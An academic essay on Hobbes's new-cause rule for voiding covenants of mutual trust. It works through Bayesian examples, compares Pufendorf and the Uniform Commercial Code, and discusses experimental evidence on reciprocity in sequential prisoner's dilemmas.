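Suppose she agrees to the trade when she is 90 per cent confident that Ben will perform, and her confidence threshold, the lowest probability at which going first is worth the risk, is 80 per cent. She then sees a sign that people who will default are four times as likely to show as people who will perform. Imagine 1,000 people about whom she knows exactly what she knew about Ben on Monday. Of these, 900 will perform and 100 will default. If 10 per cent of the performers and 40 per cent of the defaulters show the sign, that makes 90 performers and 40 defaulters. Ben is now one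 of these 130 people, so the chance that he will perform is 90/130, or about 69 per cent. This is below her threshold, so the covenant is void.

Suppose the sign is only twice as likely from a defaulter, shown by 20 per cent of defaulters and 10 per cent of performers. Then 90 performers and 20 defaulters show it, and her confidence falls to 90/110, or about 0.82. She has a good new reason for doubt, but she still has to bring the bucket.

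Ann can revise her confidence using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Let *p* be her confidence at signing that Ben will perform, and suppose the sign is *L* times as likely if he will default as if he will perform. The sign then divides the odds that he will perform, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *L*. With a threshold of 0.8, she needs odds of at least 4 to 1. She began with 9 to 1, so the sign releases her only if *L* is more than 9/4, or 2.25. The table gives the value *L* must exceed for other starting levels of confidence.

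| Confidence at signing | Odds of performance | *L* needed to void the covenant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 4.6 to 1 | more than 1.14 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | more than 2.25 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | more than 4.75 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | more than 24.75 |

A person who was barely willing to make the covenant can therefore withdraw on almost any new sign, while one who trusted the other side completely needs strong evidence. This is a little uncomfortable, because it rewards people for making promises they half expect to abandon. Small signs also add up, so two independent signs, each twice as likely from a defaulter as from someone who will perform, have the same effect as one that is four times as likely. If Ann was watching for a sign and it does not appear, her confidence should rise, from 0.9 to about 0.93 with the figures of 10 and 40 per cent.

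Hobbes's wording varies on how much doubt is enough to void a covenant. In 1640 he excused the first performer if the other party was "likely not to perform", which suggests a chance of performance below one half. In *De Cive* it is enough that performance is not likely. The English *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks edition) has "any reasonable suspicion", which seems to require much less doubt. No single probability would suit both low and high stakes, and perhaps Hobbes was not trying to give one.

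Hobbes's rule and the calculation also give different answers in two cases. In one, Ann agrees to the trade at a confidence of 0.7, below her threshold, because she is careless or too polite to refuse. Nothing happens afterwards to give her a new cause for suspicion, so the rule binds her to her promise even though going first remains a bad risk. Hobbes could say that by contracting she showed she thought the risk worth taking, and that Ben was entitled to take her at her word. A passage in the next chapter of *Leviathan* seems to release people like her from their promises, and commentators disagree about how to reconcile it with the new-cause rule.

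In the other case, Ann's confidence stays at 0.9 and the stakes rise. Suppose she stood to gain 10 from the trade and to lose 40 if Ben cheated. On Tuesday her only other bucket splits, so she would now lose 110 if he cheated. Her threshold rises from 0.8 to 110/120, or about 0.92, which is above her confidence. The split bucket is a new fact, but Hobbes wrote of a new fact "or other sign" of the will not to perform, and "other" implies that the new fact must itself be such a sign. The split bucket is no evidence about Ben's will, so although the bargain is now worse for Ann, she has no new reason to suspect him.

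### Rumours, arms, accidents and provocations

Suppose that Carol tells Ann on Tuesday that Ben is planning to keep the barrel. The strength of this evidence depends on how often Carol would say so if it were false. If she would say it 60 per cent of the time when it was true and 30 per cent of the time when it was false, the rumour is twice as likely if Ben plans to default, and the covenant stands. If Carol wants the bucket for herself, she has a motive to say it whether or not it is true, and Ann should hardly change her mind. The note in *De Cive* seems stricter still, since it requires the token of bad faith to come from the other party, a phrase that *Leviathan* lacks. Even under the note, Ann could reasonably count the rumour as evidence of something Ben had said or done.

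Buying weapons is more ambiguous. Hobbes pointed out that travellers carry swords because they fear thieves. Honest people in the state of nature buy arms too, so a purchase is only weak evidence of bad intent. Whether it voids a covenant depends on the stakes. Suppose a party who means to default is one and a half times as likely to arm as one who means to perform. Ann's confidence in Ben would fall from 0.9 to about 0.86, which is still enough when only a bucket is at stake. If a prince had promised to pull down his forts at a confidence of 0.992, with a threshold of 0.99, his confidence would fall to about 0.988 and he would be free to keep them. A neighbour who buys ladders as tall as one's own walls gives a much clearer sign of bad intent than one who repairs his own walls.

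Accidents fit Hobbes's wording badly. Suppose the barrel burns on Tuesday, before Ann has done anything. The fire is a new fact and gives her good reason to doubt that she will get a barrel, but it is not a sign that Ben is unwilling to keep his promise. On Hobbes's rule for accidents, Ben still owes the barrel's value or an honest effort, so strictly speaking Ann should bring her bucket and accept the price of a barrel in return. That is fair if Ben can pay. If the fire took everything he had, she would be giving up her bucket for an honest effort that might produce nothing, and her reason for promising would be gone, just as it would be if he were a cheat. However, if Ben sells the barrel to Carol on Tuesday, his inability to deliver it is a sign that he is unwilling to keep his promise.

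Ann might also have provoked the sign she complains of. Suppose she posts two armed cousins outside Ben's gate, and he bars the gate and hides the barrel. Most people would do the same, whatever they had meant to do on Friday. If 80 per cent of performers and 90 per cent of defaulters would react this way, her confidence that he will perform falls only to 0.89, and she has learned very little about what he intended.

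But Ben may have meant to deliver on Monday and changed his mind because of the cousins. Ann's fear is then correct. Hobbes did not make the right of self-defence conditional on good behaviour, so it is hard to see how he could require her to go first. He would still have grounds to condemn her, because the laws of nature require people to seek peace and forbid them to show hatred or contempt for one another. If she posted the cousins to escape the bargain, she acted in bad faith. So a covenant can be void through the fault of the person who benefits.

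### Fear of the other side's fear

Ann may also have a second-order suspicion, where she doesn't doubt Ben's character but fears him because she thinks he may be afraid of her. Hobbes described people in the state of nature as living in "perpetual diffidence", or constant distrust, and studying how to "preoccupate" each other, or act first.

The bucket trade is fairly safe from this problem, because by Friday Ben has the bucket and nothing left to fear from Ann. At most he might doubt on Tuesday that she will come, and let the barrel go to somebody else. The problem is worse where both sides have to act at once, or keep a promise every day, as in a truce.

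Suppose that Ann and Ben agree to come unarmed to a shared well, and that each has to decide before seeing what the other has done. With the payoffs of the assurance game, coming unarmed is worth it only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Ben prefers peace, which would be enough if everyone who preferred peace came unarmed. But she also thinks that, if he does prefer peace, there is a one-in-four chance that he distrusts her too much to leave his sword at home. The probability that he comes unarmed is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, so she takes her own sword, even though her opinion of his motives has not changed. If Ben can work out what she is thinking, he has a better reason than before to bring his.

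The new-cause rule offers some protection here. Ann and Ben both knew on Monday that they might make each other nervous, so neither can cite that fear later. Something new has to happen. For example, Ben might hear a false story that Ann has poisoned a neighbour. If Ann learns that he has heard it, she has a new reason to expect him to come armed. Her reason is sound even though the story is false and Ben has done nothing yet. It meets Hobbes's requirement if a fact that makes Ben likely to change his mind counts as a sign of his will, which seems a fair extension. However, the rule only prevents fear from starting a quarrel by itself. Once Ann straps on a sword because of the story, Ben has a new reason to fear her.

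Second-order suspicion is easier to remedy than the ordinary kind because the person who has it can do something about its cause. Ann cannot easily make Ben honest, but if she worries that he believes she is a poisoner, she can drink from the well in front of him.

### Whether suspicion voids a covenant or suspends it

Hobbes described suspected covenants as void or invalid, never as postponed. The difference matters when a suspicion turns out to be mistaken. Suppose a bad sign has reduced Ann's confidence in Ben to 0.69, and he then shows her the barrel already loaded on his cart, which is three times as likely if he will perform as if he will default. Her confidence rises to about 0.87. If suspicion only suspended the covenant, she is again obliged to bring the bucket, but if it voided the covenant, either of them may walk away, even though she now trusts him.

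Whether Ann's covenant with Ben is suspended or void also affects what she may do with the bucket. Hobbes held that an earlier covenant makes a later one void, because a person who has already transferred a right cannot transfer it again. Ann can therefore validly promise the bucket to Carol only if her covenant with Ben is void, not merely suspended. If Carol makes her a better offer, Ann has a reason to welcome a suspicion that voids the covenant with Ben.

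Hobbes's argument seems to support only suspending Ann's obligation. She is excused because going first would be too dangerous, so her excuse should last only as long as the danger. If a government can oblige her to go first by removing her fear, as Hobbes held, it is not obvious why a loaded cart could not do the same.

The best argument for treating the covenant as void rather than suspended is that a suspension needs an end, and nobody in the state of nature can set one. Ben could keep Ann waiting for months, unable to use or trade the bucket, by offering one unconvincing reassurance after another. If the covenant is void, she can use the bucket to feed her animals, or sell it. She still isn't free to ignore Ben's explanation, because the laws of nature tell her to seek peace where she has hope of it. She and Ben can make the covenant again if both still want the trade.

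Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist who learned a good deal from Hobbes but disputed much of it, asked in *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672) whether suspicion of deceit invalidates a covenant. He summarised his answer in a shorter textbook published the following year. He accepted the new-cause rule and defended it in almost the same words as Hobbes. He thought it imprudent to trust someone whose honour is worthless, but he held that this alone does not void the agreement and that nobody can withdraw because of defects he already knew about.

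Pufendorf required more evidence than Hobbes and gave the suspicious party a more limited right. New signs must show very plainly that the other party plans to cheat once the first has performed, and even then the first performer may only hold back until he receives security against the deception. Pufendorf treated inability separately. If performance becomes impossible through nobody's fault before either side has done anything, the contract is void, which is a more sensible result for the burned barrel than Hobbes's.

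These rules reflect a different view of the harm a broken agreement does. Hobbes worried about the first performer, who may lose what he hands over. Pufendorf pointed out that a person can suffer even when he has handed over nothing, because he has arranged his affairs around the agreement. For example, Ben may have turned down Carol's bucket because Ann had promised him hers. Pufendorf also denied that the state of nature is a state of war, calling it a natural peace, though one "too full of Suspicion and Uncertainty". If most people in it can be expected to keep their agreements, it is reasonable to demand plain evidence before treating someone as a cheat.

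A follower of Hobbes would ask who decides whether the signs are plain enough. Pufendorf held that there is no judge in the state of nature, so the decision still falls to Ann. He also allowed people to take by force what they had been promised. If Ben thinks Ann's evidence is too weak, he may take the bucket, and if she thinks it is strong enough, she may resist, which Hobbes would call war. Demanding plain evidence is also dangerous when the stakes are high, because a prince who waits for unmistakable proof that his neighbour will attack may not get it until the attack has begun.

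Pufendorf's argument about the remedy is stronger than Hobbes's. A right to hold back until one has security gives the first performer all the protection Hobbes's reasoning requires, without voiding a bargain both sides may still want. Hobbes is more convincing about evidence, at least where a mistake could be fatal, but Pufendorf's point about disrupted plans carries more weight in small trades such as Ann's.

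### Demanding assurance under American law

Modern commercial law has a remedy much like Pufendorf's. Section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose rules on the sale of goods nearly every American state has adopted, lets a buyer or seller with reasonable grounds for doubting the other's performance make a written demand for adequate assurance. Until he receives it, he may suspend any performance for which he has not already received the agreed return, if doing so is commercially reasonable. If the other party receives a justified demand and fails to give adequate assurance within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed thirty days, he has repudiated the contract.

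The section closely resembles Hobbes's account. The grounds must "arise", and a party who has already received the agreed return for his performance cannot suspend it. If Ann and Ben were merchants in Ohio, a bad sign on Tuesday would let Ann keep the bucket while she waited for Ben's answer, but Ben could not use the section to keep the barrel once he had the bucket. The time limit also means that Ann would not have to wait forever.

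But each step of the procedure relies on a court. Ann first decides for herself whether her grounds are reasonable, but if Ben sues, a court may find that they were not, and then Ann has broken the contract. That risk discourages people from inventing suspicions. Between merchants, the Code has the court apply commercial standards to both the grounds and the assurance, so neither party's private judgment settles the matter. The deadline, too, is effective only because a party who repudiates may have to pay damages. In the state of nature, Ann could write to Ben demanding assurance within thirty days, but if he failed to answer, she would be in the same position as before.

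Ben's assurance would also reassure Ann less. If she doubts his promise to deliver, a second promise should not comfort her much. Under a government, even words can help, because she may be able to sue on a written assurance. Without a government, Ben has to offer something that protects her whether or not he is honest. Hobbes called this "caution", meaning security for the future. He thought that people should pardon an enemy who repents and gives it, and that peace with an enemy who refuses to give it is only fear.

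Suppose Ben leaves his axe with Ann until Friday. If being cheated would otherwise lose her 40 and the axe is worth 30 to her, her possible loss falls to 10. With a gain of 10 from the trade, her threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5, so her confidence of 0.69, which would have been too low without the axe, is now enough for her to go ahead. Ben also has more reason to perform, since he wants the axe back. But he now has to trust Ann to return it, and if she keeps both the axe and the barrel, he has no court to turn to.

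## Covenants that one side has already performed

The danger of going first and getting nothing back voids a covenant of mutual trust, but Ben no longer faces that danger once Ann has delivered the bucket on Wednesday. He may still regret the bargain and see Ann as an enemy, but Hobbes held that he owes her the barrel, even though no court can make him hand it over.

The lack of an excuse does not by itself create an obligation, so Hobbes needed a further reason why Ben must perform. When Ann delivered the bucket, Ben could see that she took his words as a firm promise. He did nothing to stop her, and in *De Cive* Hobbes took this silence as evidence that Ben was willing to perform.

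By this argument, Ben's obligation depends on whether he had a chance to object. If he meets Ann at the gate and tells her that she will get no barrel, and she leaves the bucket anyway, he may have wronged her by backing out, but she can hardly claim that his silence misled her. Hobbes did not discuss the case in which Ben is away when she comes. Ben could not have stopped her then, but he can still return the bucket, and by the same reasoning, keeping it would show that he accepts the bargain.

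In Chapter XIV of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that the party who performs first "merits" what the other has promised and has it as her due. He compared her with the winner of a race, who also merits his prize. But the winner has a chance at a prize only because the giver was kind enough to offer one, and he can claim only that it should go to him rather than to another runner. Ann, who performed first, can claim that Ben should part with something of his own. Hobbes based this kind of claim on the first performer's own power and the other party's need. Ann had something Ben wanted, and he had to offer a barrel to get it.

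Hobbes returned to the second performer in Chapter XV, in his reply to the Foole, who asks why people should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit them. Hobbes set aside mutual promises where neither side has any security, and considered only cases where one party has already performed or where a power exists to make the other perform. Ben's case is of the first kind, which needs no government. Hobbes answered that it is reasonable for Ben to perform, because nobody survives a state of war without allies, and a known cheat cannot count on having any.

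Ann may know on Tuesday that Ben will be obliged to deliver once he has the bucket, but this gives her no reason to go first. His obligation makes him more likely to deliver only if he cares about it or fears the consequences of defaulting. Hobbes could therefore consistently hold that the second performer is bound and that the first cannot rely on him.

### Ransom and promises made from fear

Hobbes's main example of someone who performs second in the state of nature is a prisoner who buys his life. A soldier captures an enemy, who promises him a hundred pounds, and the soldier releases him before receiving the money. The soldier has performed his side of the covenant by sparing a man he had a right to kill. The prisoner has received his life and still owes the payment.

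The prisoner's obligation depends on the captor's trust. Hobbes wrote that prisoners of war are obliged to pay "if trusted with the payment of their Ransome". A passage on slaves in *De Cive*, which Eggers quotes in Latin, makes the same distinction. The slave is obliged because his master does not keep him chained or locked up, and sparing his life is not enough. On this view, a captive kept under guard until the money arrives would be free to escape if he could.

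Hobbes thought the prisoner's promise was binding even though he made it only because he was afraid of dying. In *The Elements of Law* he argued that people also make promises out of greed, and that actions done from either passion are voluntary. He saw no reason why fear should make a promise less firm. In *De Cive* he added that if fear voided promises, it would also void the promises by which people set up governments, since they make those out of fear of being killed by one another. He also pointed out that a captor would be a fool to release anyone whose promise of ransom did not bind.

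The prisoner's fear also differs from the suspicion that voids a covenant of mutual trust. He feared what the captor would do if they made no bargain, whereas Ann, before Wednesday, might fear that Ben will not keep their bargain. Once the prisoner is released, he has no reason to fear that the captor will break the bargain, because the captor has already done his part.

The argument about foolish captors shows why prisoners in general benefit if promises to pay ransom are binding. Suppose a captor gains 75 from a released prisoner who pays and loses 25 from one who rejoins his army without paying. The captor's confidence threshold is then 25/100, so he should release anyone more than 25 per cent likely to pay. If prisoners never paid, he would do better to kill them. But this gives a prisoner already safe at home no selfish reason to pay, unless he expects to be captured again or needs people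 to trust him for some other purpose.

Hobbes extended the rule to a man who promises money to a thief under a government. The man must pay unless the civil law releases him. This is harder to accept because the captor in the state of nature spared someone he had a right to kill, while the thief had no such right, so his victim is paying for what the thief already owed him. Hobbes's general rule in *De Cive* was that a promise binds if the promiser has received some benefit and both the promise and the thing promised are lawful. The victim has benefited from staying alive, but it is doubtful whether that should count as a benefit from the thief. Hobbes left it to the law to protect the victim.

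### The weaker prince and duties to refrain

After the example of the prisoner, Hobbes gave the example of a weak prince who signs a bad peace from fear. The prince must keep the peace unless a new and just cause of fear arises. Hobbes gave no such exception for the prisoner and did not explain the difference.

The likely explanation is that the prisoner has received everything he bargained for and the prince has not. Suppose the prince gave up two border towns in return for a stronger prince's promise not to invade. He has had peace so far, but he still depends on the promise for peace in the future. If he learns that the stronger prince is preparing an attack, he has the same reason to stop relying on the treaty as Ann would have to keep her bucket after a bad sign on Tuesday.

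A promise not to invade may be impossible to finish performing. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes held that a covenant to do something at a certain time ends when that time comes, whether the person keeps it or breaks it. A covenant not to do something, with no time limit, is a covenant never to do it. It ends only when the person breaks it or dies, or when the other party releases them. A prince who has kept such a promise for thirty years has therefore not finished performing it. If the promise is instead a thirty-year truce, each side that keeps it has done all it promised when the truce ends.

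In a permanent peace where both sides promise only to refrain, neither side ever finishes performing while the other still has to perform. Even if each day of restraint is a benefit that the receiving side must return, both princes have already returned it if both refrained yesterday, and each again depends on what the other will do today. So a permanent peace seems to remain a covenant of mutual trust for as long as it lasts, and a new cause of fear can void it at any time.

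A peace on unequal terms can leave the weaker side owing payment for peace it has already received. Suppose the weaker prince promises to pay a thousand crowns every December for the past year's peace. Early one December, before he has paid, he sees the stronger prince's troops gathering at the border. He may treat next year's peace as void. But the stronger prince has already kept the past year's peace, so the weaker prince is the second performer, and the ransom example suggests that he must pay. His money may then fund the invasion. Hobbes required prisoners to pay ransom to an enemy, who could also spend it on weapons, but he denied that anyone can give up the right to defend his life. If paying would leave the prince unable to defend himself, that right seems to allow him to withhold the money, at least until the danger has passed.

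A duty to refrain can also fall on one side alone. In *De Cive*, a man captured by a robber promises to pay him a hundred pounds the next day and never to help anyone arrest him. The robber has done his part once he lets the man go. The man will finish paying tomorrow, but his promise not to help with an arrest binds him for life. Suspecting that the robber will break faith does not release him, because the robber has promised nothing more. If the robber attacks him again, he may fight back, since he could not have validly promised not to defend himself.

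Suspicion can therefore void a duty to refrain only while the other side still has something to do. The prince's treaty and the captive's promise may both last a lifetime, but only the prince is still waiting for the other party to perform.

### Whether the obligation depends on interest

The second performer already has what he wanted and might be better off keeping what he owes as well, so his case is a good test of competing accounts of why covenants oblige. According to Eggers, D. D. Raphael and Brian Barry revised the traditional reading of Hobbes in the 1960s. They accepted its view that his laws of nature are rules of self-interest but made an exception for covenants. On their reading, Ben owes the barrel simply because he freely bound himself to deliver it, whatever he stands to gain or lose. Raphael called this obligation "artificial", in contrast to the "natural" obligation to follow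 the laws of nature.

Several passages in *The Elements of Law* support them. Hobbes wrote there that an oath adds nothing to the obligation of a covenant and only makes breaking it more dangerous, which suggests that the obligation does not come from the danger. He also claimed that a person who breaks a covenant contradicts himself, by willing to do and not to do the same thing at the same time. If that were right, Ben would have a reason to deliver that did not depend on his interests.

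Eggers replies that there is no contradiction, because Ben's will can change between Monday and Friday, and on Hobbes's theory of the will Ben cannot prevent this. Eggers notes that Hobbes removed the claim about willing both things at once from *Leviathan*, and that he wrote in the Latin edition of 1668 that nobody is master of tomorrow's will. In the same edition, Hobbes wrote that the obligation of a lawful covenant comes from the law of nature.

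Eggers also argues that a duty independent of interest would require everyone to be capable of acting from duty. Hobbes thought the unjust person keeps his word only from fear of punishment. Even the just person, as Eggers reads Hobbes, acts from a settled inclination to deal fairly and does not need the thought of duty to move him. Raphael and Barry could answer that people can have a duty even if it does not move them, but Eggers finds it absurd to tell people they ought to do something for a reason that could never affect them.

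Eggers's textual case is strong, especially for *Leviathan*, but one part seems mistaken. He counts Hobbes's references to the benefit already received as support for the prudential reading. But a benefit that Ben already has gives him no self-interested reason to hand over the barrel, since he keeps the bucket either way. In *Leviathan*, the benefit is evidence that Ben meant to transfer the right to the barrel. It explains how Ben became obligated, which both readings can accept.

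The prudential reading also has to explain why Ben should deliver when nobody will find out. The war would go on if people generally broke their covenants, but that doesn't give Ben enough reason to deliver, because his keeping one barrel will not cause general default. Hobbes's answer to the Foole provides part of the explanation: Ben can never be sure that his default will stay secret, and he could die if he lost his allies. That is a good reason when the barrel is worth little and the risk of discovery is real, but a weaker one when a person stands to gain a kingdom or the only witness is dead. Raphael and Barry can readily explain why a person should perform in those cases, though less of Hobbes's text supports their readings.

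### Dividing an exchange into stages

Since the second performer is bound and the first takes all the risk, Ann has a reason to make her first delivery small. Suppose she wants to trade ten sacks of grain for ten loads of firewood. She gains 1 from each sack she exchanges for a load and loses 4 on each sack she delivers for nothing. If she hands over all ten sacks at once, she could gain 10 or lose 40, so her confidence threshold is 40/50, or 0.8.

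Ann could deliver one sack and wait for one load before delivering the next. After the first sack, Ben owes her a load, and both still have to perform the other nine exchanges. If he withholds the load, she has a new cause for suspicion and can stop. Suppose for now that anyone who honours the first stage will honour all the others. Ann then gains 10 if Ben is honest and loses 4 if he is not, so her threshold falls to 4/14, or about 0.29.

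With a total gain *b*, a total loss *c* and *n* equal stages, the threshold is

(*c*/*n*)/(*b* + *c*/*n*) = *c*/(*nb* + *c*).

Two stages would reduce Ann's threshold to 0.67, and five would reduce it to 0.44.

The weak point is the assumption about Ben. If he cares only about his own gain, he may deliver nine loads to keep the grain coming and withhold the tenth, when Ann has nothing more to offer. Ann can foresee this and withhold her tenth sack. That makes the ninth exchange the last one, so Ben has a reason to cheat there. The same reasoning applies to the eighth exchange and so on back to the first. If both are selfish, and both know it and can reason this far ahead, they will never start trading.

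Ann may still do well if Ben waits until the last stage to cheat. By then she has gained 9 from nine completed exchanges, so losing 4 on the tenth leaves her 5 ahead. She breaks even if he cheats at the fifth stage and loses overall only if he cheats earlier. This depends on each stage being worth something by itself. A prince who agrees to pull down ten forts in turn may become defenceless after the third, and he may gain nothing from the treaty until his neighbour's last fort is gone.

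Leaving the number of stages open can also help. If Ben always thinks that another exchange may follow, he may lose future grain by cheating now. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, give the condition under which selfish players have reason to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where a player who is cheated never cooperates again. The chance of another round must be at least the extra payoff from cheating once, divided by the difference between the cheat's payoff and the payoff when nobody cooperates. In their experiment a cheat got 33 points, mutual cooperation gave each player 22, and mutual refusal gave each 15, so the chance had to be at least 11/18, or about 61 per cent. They set the chance at 60 per cent so that selfish players who knew each other to be selfish would have no reason to cooperate.

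### How often second movers reciprocate

Reuben and Suetens used this game to find out who would cheat at the end. In their main treatment, thirty pairs of participants took fixed roles as first and second mover. Before each round, second movers decided how they would respond to cooperation and to defection if the round was the last, and how they would respond if another followed. Reuben and Suetens could therefore compare what the same person would do in the last round and in an earlier one.

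In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) studied exchanges without repetition. They had 106 online workers and 143 students play eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and no feedback between games. The table gives, for both studies, the share of second movers' choices that were cooperative. The figures for Baader and colleagues are added up from the strategies they report.

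| Second movers | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Reuben and Suetens, another round to follow | 48% | 12% |
| Reuben and Suetens, last round | 21% | 6% |
| Baader and colleagues, online workers | 50% | 17% |
| Baader and colleagues, students | 44% | 10% |

Second movers were much more likely to cooperate with someone who had cooperated first. *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clark and Sefton, 2001), an earlier experiment, also found that the first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than any other factor tested. But no more than about half of the second movers in any of these groups cooperated in return.

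Whether that is enough depends on the stakes, as it did for Ann. A first mover in Reuben and Suetens's game received 22 points if the second mover reciprocated and 10 if he did not, compared with 15 if neither cooperated. Her threshold was therefore 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Second movers reciprocated 48 per cent of the time when another round would follow, just above the threshold, but only 21 per cent of the time in the last round. Some second movers also cooperated with defectors, however, so even at the 48 per cent rate a first mover would have earned more on average in the current round by defecting.

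The results also support the worry about the last stage. The most common strategy, at 44 per cent, was never to cooperate. The second most common, at 33 per cent, was to reciprocate while more rounds remained and defect in the last. Only 6 per cent reciprocated in both situations, and about 5 per cent cooperated whatever happened.

With these proportions, Ann would do much better to trade her grain in stages than to deliver it all at once. If we leave out the 13 per cent with other strategies, and assume that the 44 per cent would cheat her at the first stage, the 33 per cent at the tenth, and the rest never, she would gain about 1 on average from trading in ten stages. If she delivered all the grain at once, everyone in the first two groups would cheat her, and she would lose about 34 on average. Real partners may behave differently when more is at stake, but the comparison shows that staging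 can be worthwhile even when many people would cheat at the end.

The second mover's temptation to cheat also matters. When Baader and colleagues raised the payoff from cheating from 600 points to 800 in one pair of games, the share of online workers who cooperated only with cooperators fell from 44 to 27 per cent. Participants also responded to the harm they would do. In another pair of games, cutting a betrayed first mover's payoff from 180 points to 40 raised the corresponding share of students from 36 to 48 per cent. The larger possible loss also raised the first mover's threshold from 69 to 78 per cent, so the share rose roughly in line with the threshold but remained much too low to justify going first.

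Most participants changed strategy between games, so people do not divide neatly into those who reciprocate and those who cheat. In a further experiment with 97 student second movers and 64 games, only 12 per cent always took their own higher payoff after the first mover cooperated, and 6 per cent always reciprocated. Ann would learn something from Ben's honesty over a sack of grain, but less than she might hope about how he would behave if a farm were at stake.

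None of these second movers had promised anything. In Hobbes's terms, the first mover's cooperation was closer to a free gift than to performing a covenant, and the second mover owed gratitude. Talking and promising raise cooperation in other experiments, so these rates probably understate how often people would keep an actual covenant once the other side had performed.

Having one party go first may also make cooperation easier in the first place. *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, by Ghidoni and Suetens, compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players moved in turn with ones in which they moved at the same time. Taking turns raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, but made little difference when they were very weak or very strong. Ghidoni and Suetens attribute the effect to reduced uncertainty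 about what the other player will do, since the second mover already knows what the first has done.

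## Whether any covenant of mutual trust is valid before there is a state

Hobbes is clear that Ben owes Ann a barrel once he has her bucket, but less clear about whether they owe each other anything before then. Suppose they agree to the trade on Monday. On Tuesday, Ann hears no rumours and Ben buys no weapons, but Ann decides she would rather keep her bucket. According to chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, she wrongs Ben if she stays at home on Wednesday, because no new cause of fear has arisen, but she seems free to stay at home according to chapter 15, because she and Ben never had a valid covenant.

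### The conflict between chapters 14 and 15

In chapter 15, Hobbes argues that covenants of mutual trust are invalid where either side fears that the other will not perform. Injustice is the breaking of a covenant, so there can be no injustice until the cause of that fear is removed, which "cannot be done" while people are in the natural condition of war. He concludes that the validity of covenants "begins not but with the constitution of a civil power" strong enough to make people keep them. In his reply to the Foole, he sets aside mutual promises made without security because "such promises are no covenants".

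The two chapters differ over what can count as a cause of fear. In chapter 15 the cause is that no one can punish a cheat. Ann already knew that on Monday, so under the new-cause rule it cannot excuse her on Wednesday.

Hobbes clearly meant the new-cause rule to apply in the state of nature. Soon after stating it, he applies it, "as hath been said before", to the weak prince's treaty, and princes have no common power over them. The conflict therefore cannot be removed by confining the rule to people who live under a government. The order of the paragraphs would allow that reading, since Hobbes states the rule just after explaining that the first performer must perform in a civil state.

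Chapter 22 supports the same conclusion. Hobbes explains there why the subjects of a state don't need private leagues, and he describes a league as a connection of people by covenants. Where nobody can compel the members to perform, a league "is so long only valid as there ariseth no just cause of distrust". He infers that leagues between commonwealths are lawful and also "profitable for the time they last". His account of leagues also covers individuals, even though they, unlike states, can be killed in their sleep. He adds in passing that the members of a league also lack a common power "in the condition of mere nature", which is his phrase for the situation of individuals.

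A defensive league is usually a covenant of mutual trust, because nobody does anything until someone attacks. Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on such leagues, since its main premise is that nobody can survive a war of all against all without confederates. So within a few lines Hobbes denies that unsecured mutual promises are covenants, but rests his case for honesty on what look like such promises. He could consistently answer that confederates help one another out of interest, and that a debt arises only when one of them has received help. But in chapter 22 he calls leagues valid, not merely useful.

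The sentence about civil power is too strong even for covenants that one side has already performed. Michael Green, who teaches philosophy at Pomona, shows this in a seminar handout, Pomona College's *Justice and obligation* (2013), by collecting passages in which Hobbes makes three claims:

- Nothing is unjust in the state of nature.
- Injustice is the breaking of a valid covenant.
- Some covenants in the state of nature are valid, such as the prisoner's promise of ransom.

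If all three claims were true, the prisoner could break a valid covenant, and so commit an injustice, in a condition where nothing is unjust. Hobbes says that the ransom is owed, and his definition of injustice is central to his theory, so the first claim needs qualifying. Once we accept that he overstated it, his remark that validity begins with civil power is weaker evidence against covenants of mutual trust as well.

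Hobbes had a second argument for the first claim, which starts from the scholastic definition of justice as the constant will to give everyone his own. Before there is a state, everybody has a right to everything, so nobody has anything of his own and justice has nothing to apply to. This argument may be sound for property, but it does not extend to covenants. Ann owns a barrel only if everyone else has a duty to leave it alone, but Ben can owe it to her even if he is the only one who has given up a right to it. Hobbes's account of transfer allows Ben to give up his right while Carol keeps hers.

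### The rule in four texts

The four versions of the theory state the rule differently.

| Text | When a covenant of mutual trust fails in the state of nature |
|---|---|
| *The Elements of Law* (1640) | Always: such covenants are "of none effect" |
| *De Cive* (1642, notes 1647) | If a just suspicion arises, which the note limits to new causes |
| English *Leviathan* (1651) | Upon any reasonable suspicion with a new cause, though chapter 15 seems to void them all |
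| Latin *Leviathan* (1668) | If any suspicion about performance intervenes |

The earliest version of Hobbes's view is in a chapter of *The Elements of Law* called *Of the Divesting Natural Right by Gift*. Hobbes explains that a covenant takes away the liberty to perform or not, and that "where liberty ceaseth, there beginneth obligation". In the next paragraph he makes an exception for covenants of mutual trust between people whom nobody can compel.

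Hobbes's reason supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. He writes that there is no reason for one side to perform first "if the other be likely not to perform". But his conclusion excuses the side due to perform first even when the other is likely to perform. He corrects this in *De Cive*, where a covenant is void only if a just suspicion arises.

This looks more like refinement than a change of mind, though it may also have had a deeper reason. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, argues that the early Hobbes took a contract to bind by a kind of physical necessity. Once someone has willed the contract, deliberation is over and the act must follow. Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes came to see that this left no room for contracts to become void. Such a mechanical theory would make the new-cause rule hard to state, because if Monday's agreement fixed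 Ann's will, no sign on Tuesday could release it. By *Leviathan*, Hobbes had given up the theory and moved the new-cause rule from a note into the main text. But this can explain only part of the change, because *De Cive* already let suspicion void a covenant when, on Kiesselbach's account, Hobbes still held the mechanical theory.

Kiesselbach also cites François Tricaud's observation that *De Cive* describes the state of nature mainly by the absence of contracts, and *Leviathan* mainly by the absence of a sovereign. If that is right, *Leviathan*'s description leaves more room for covenants without a sovereign.

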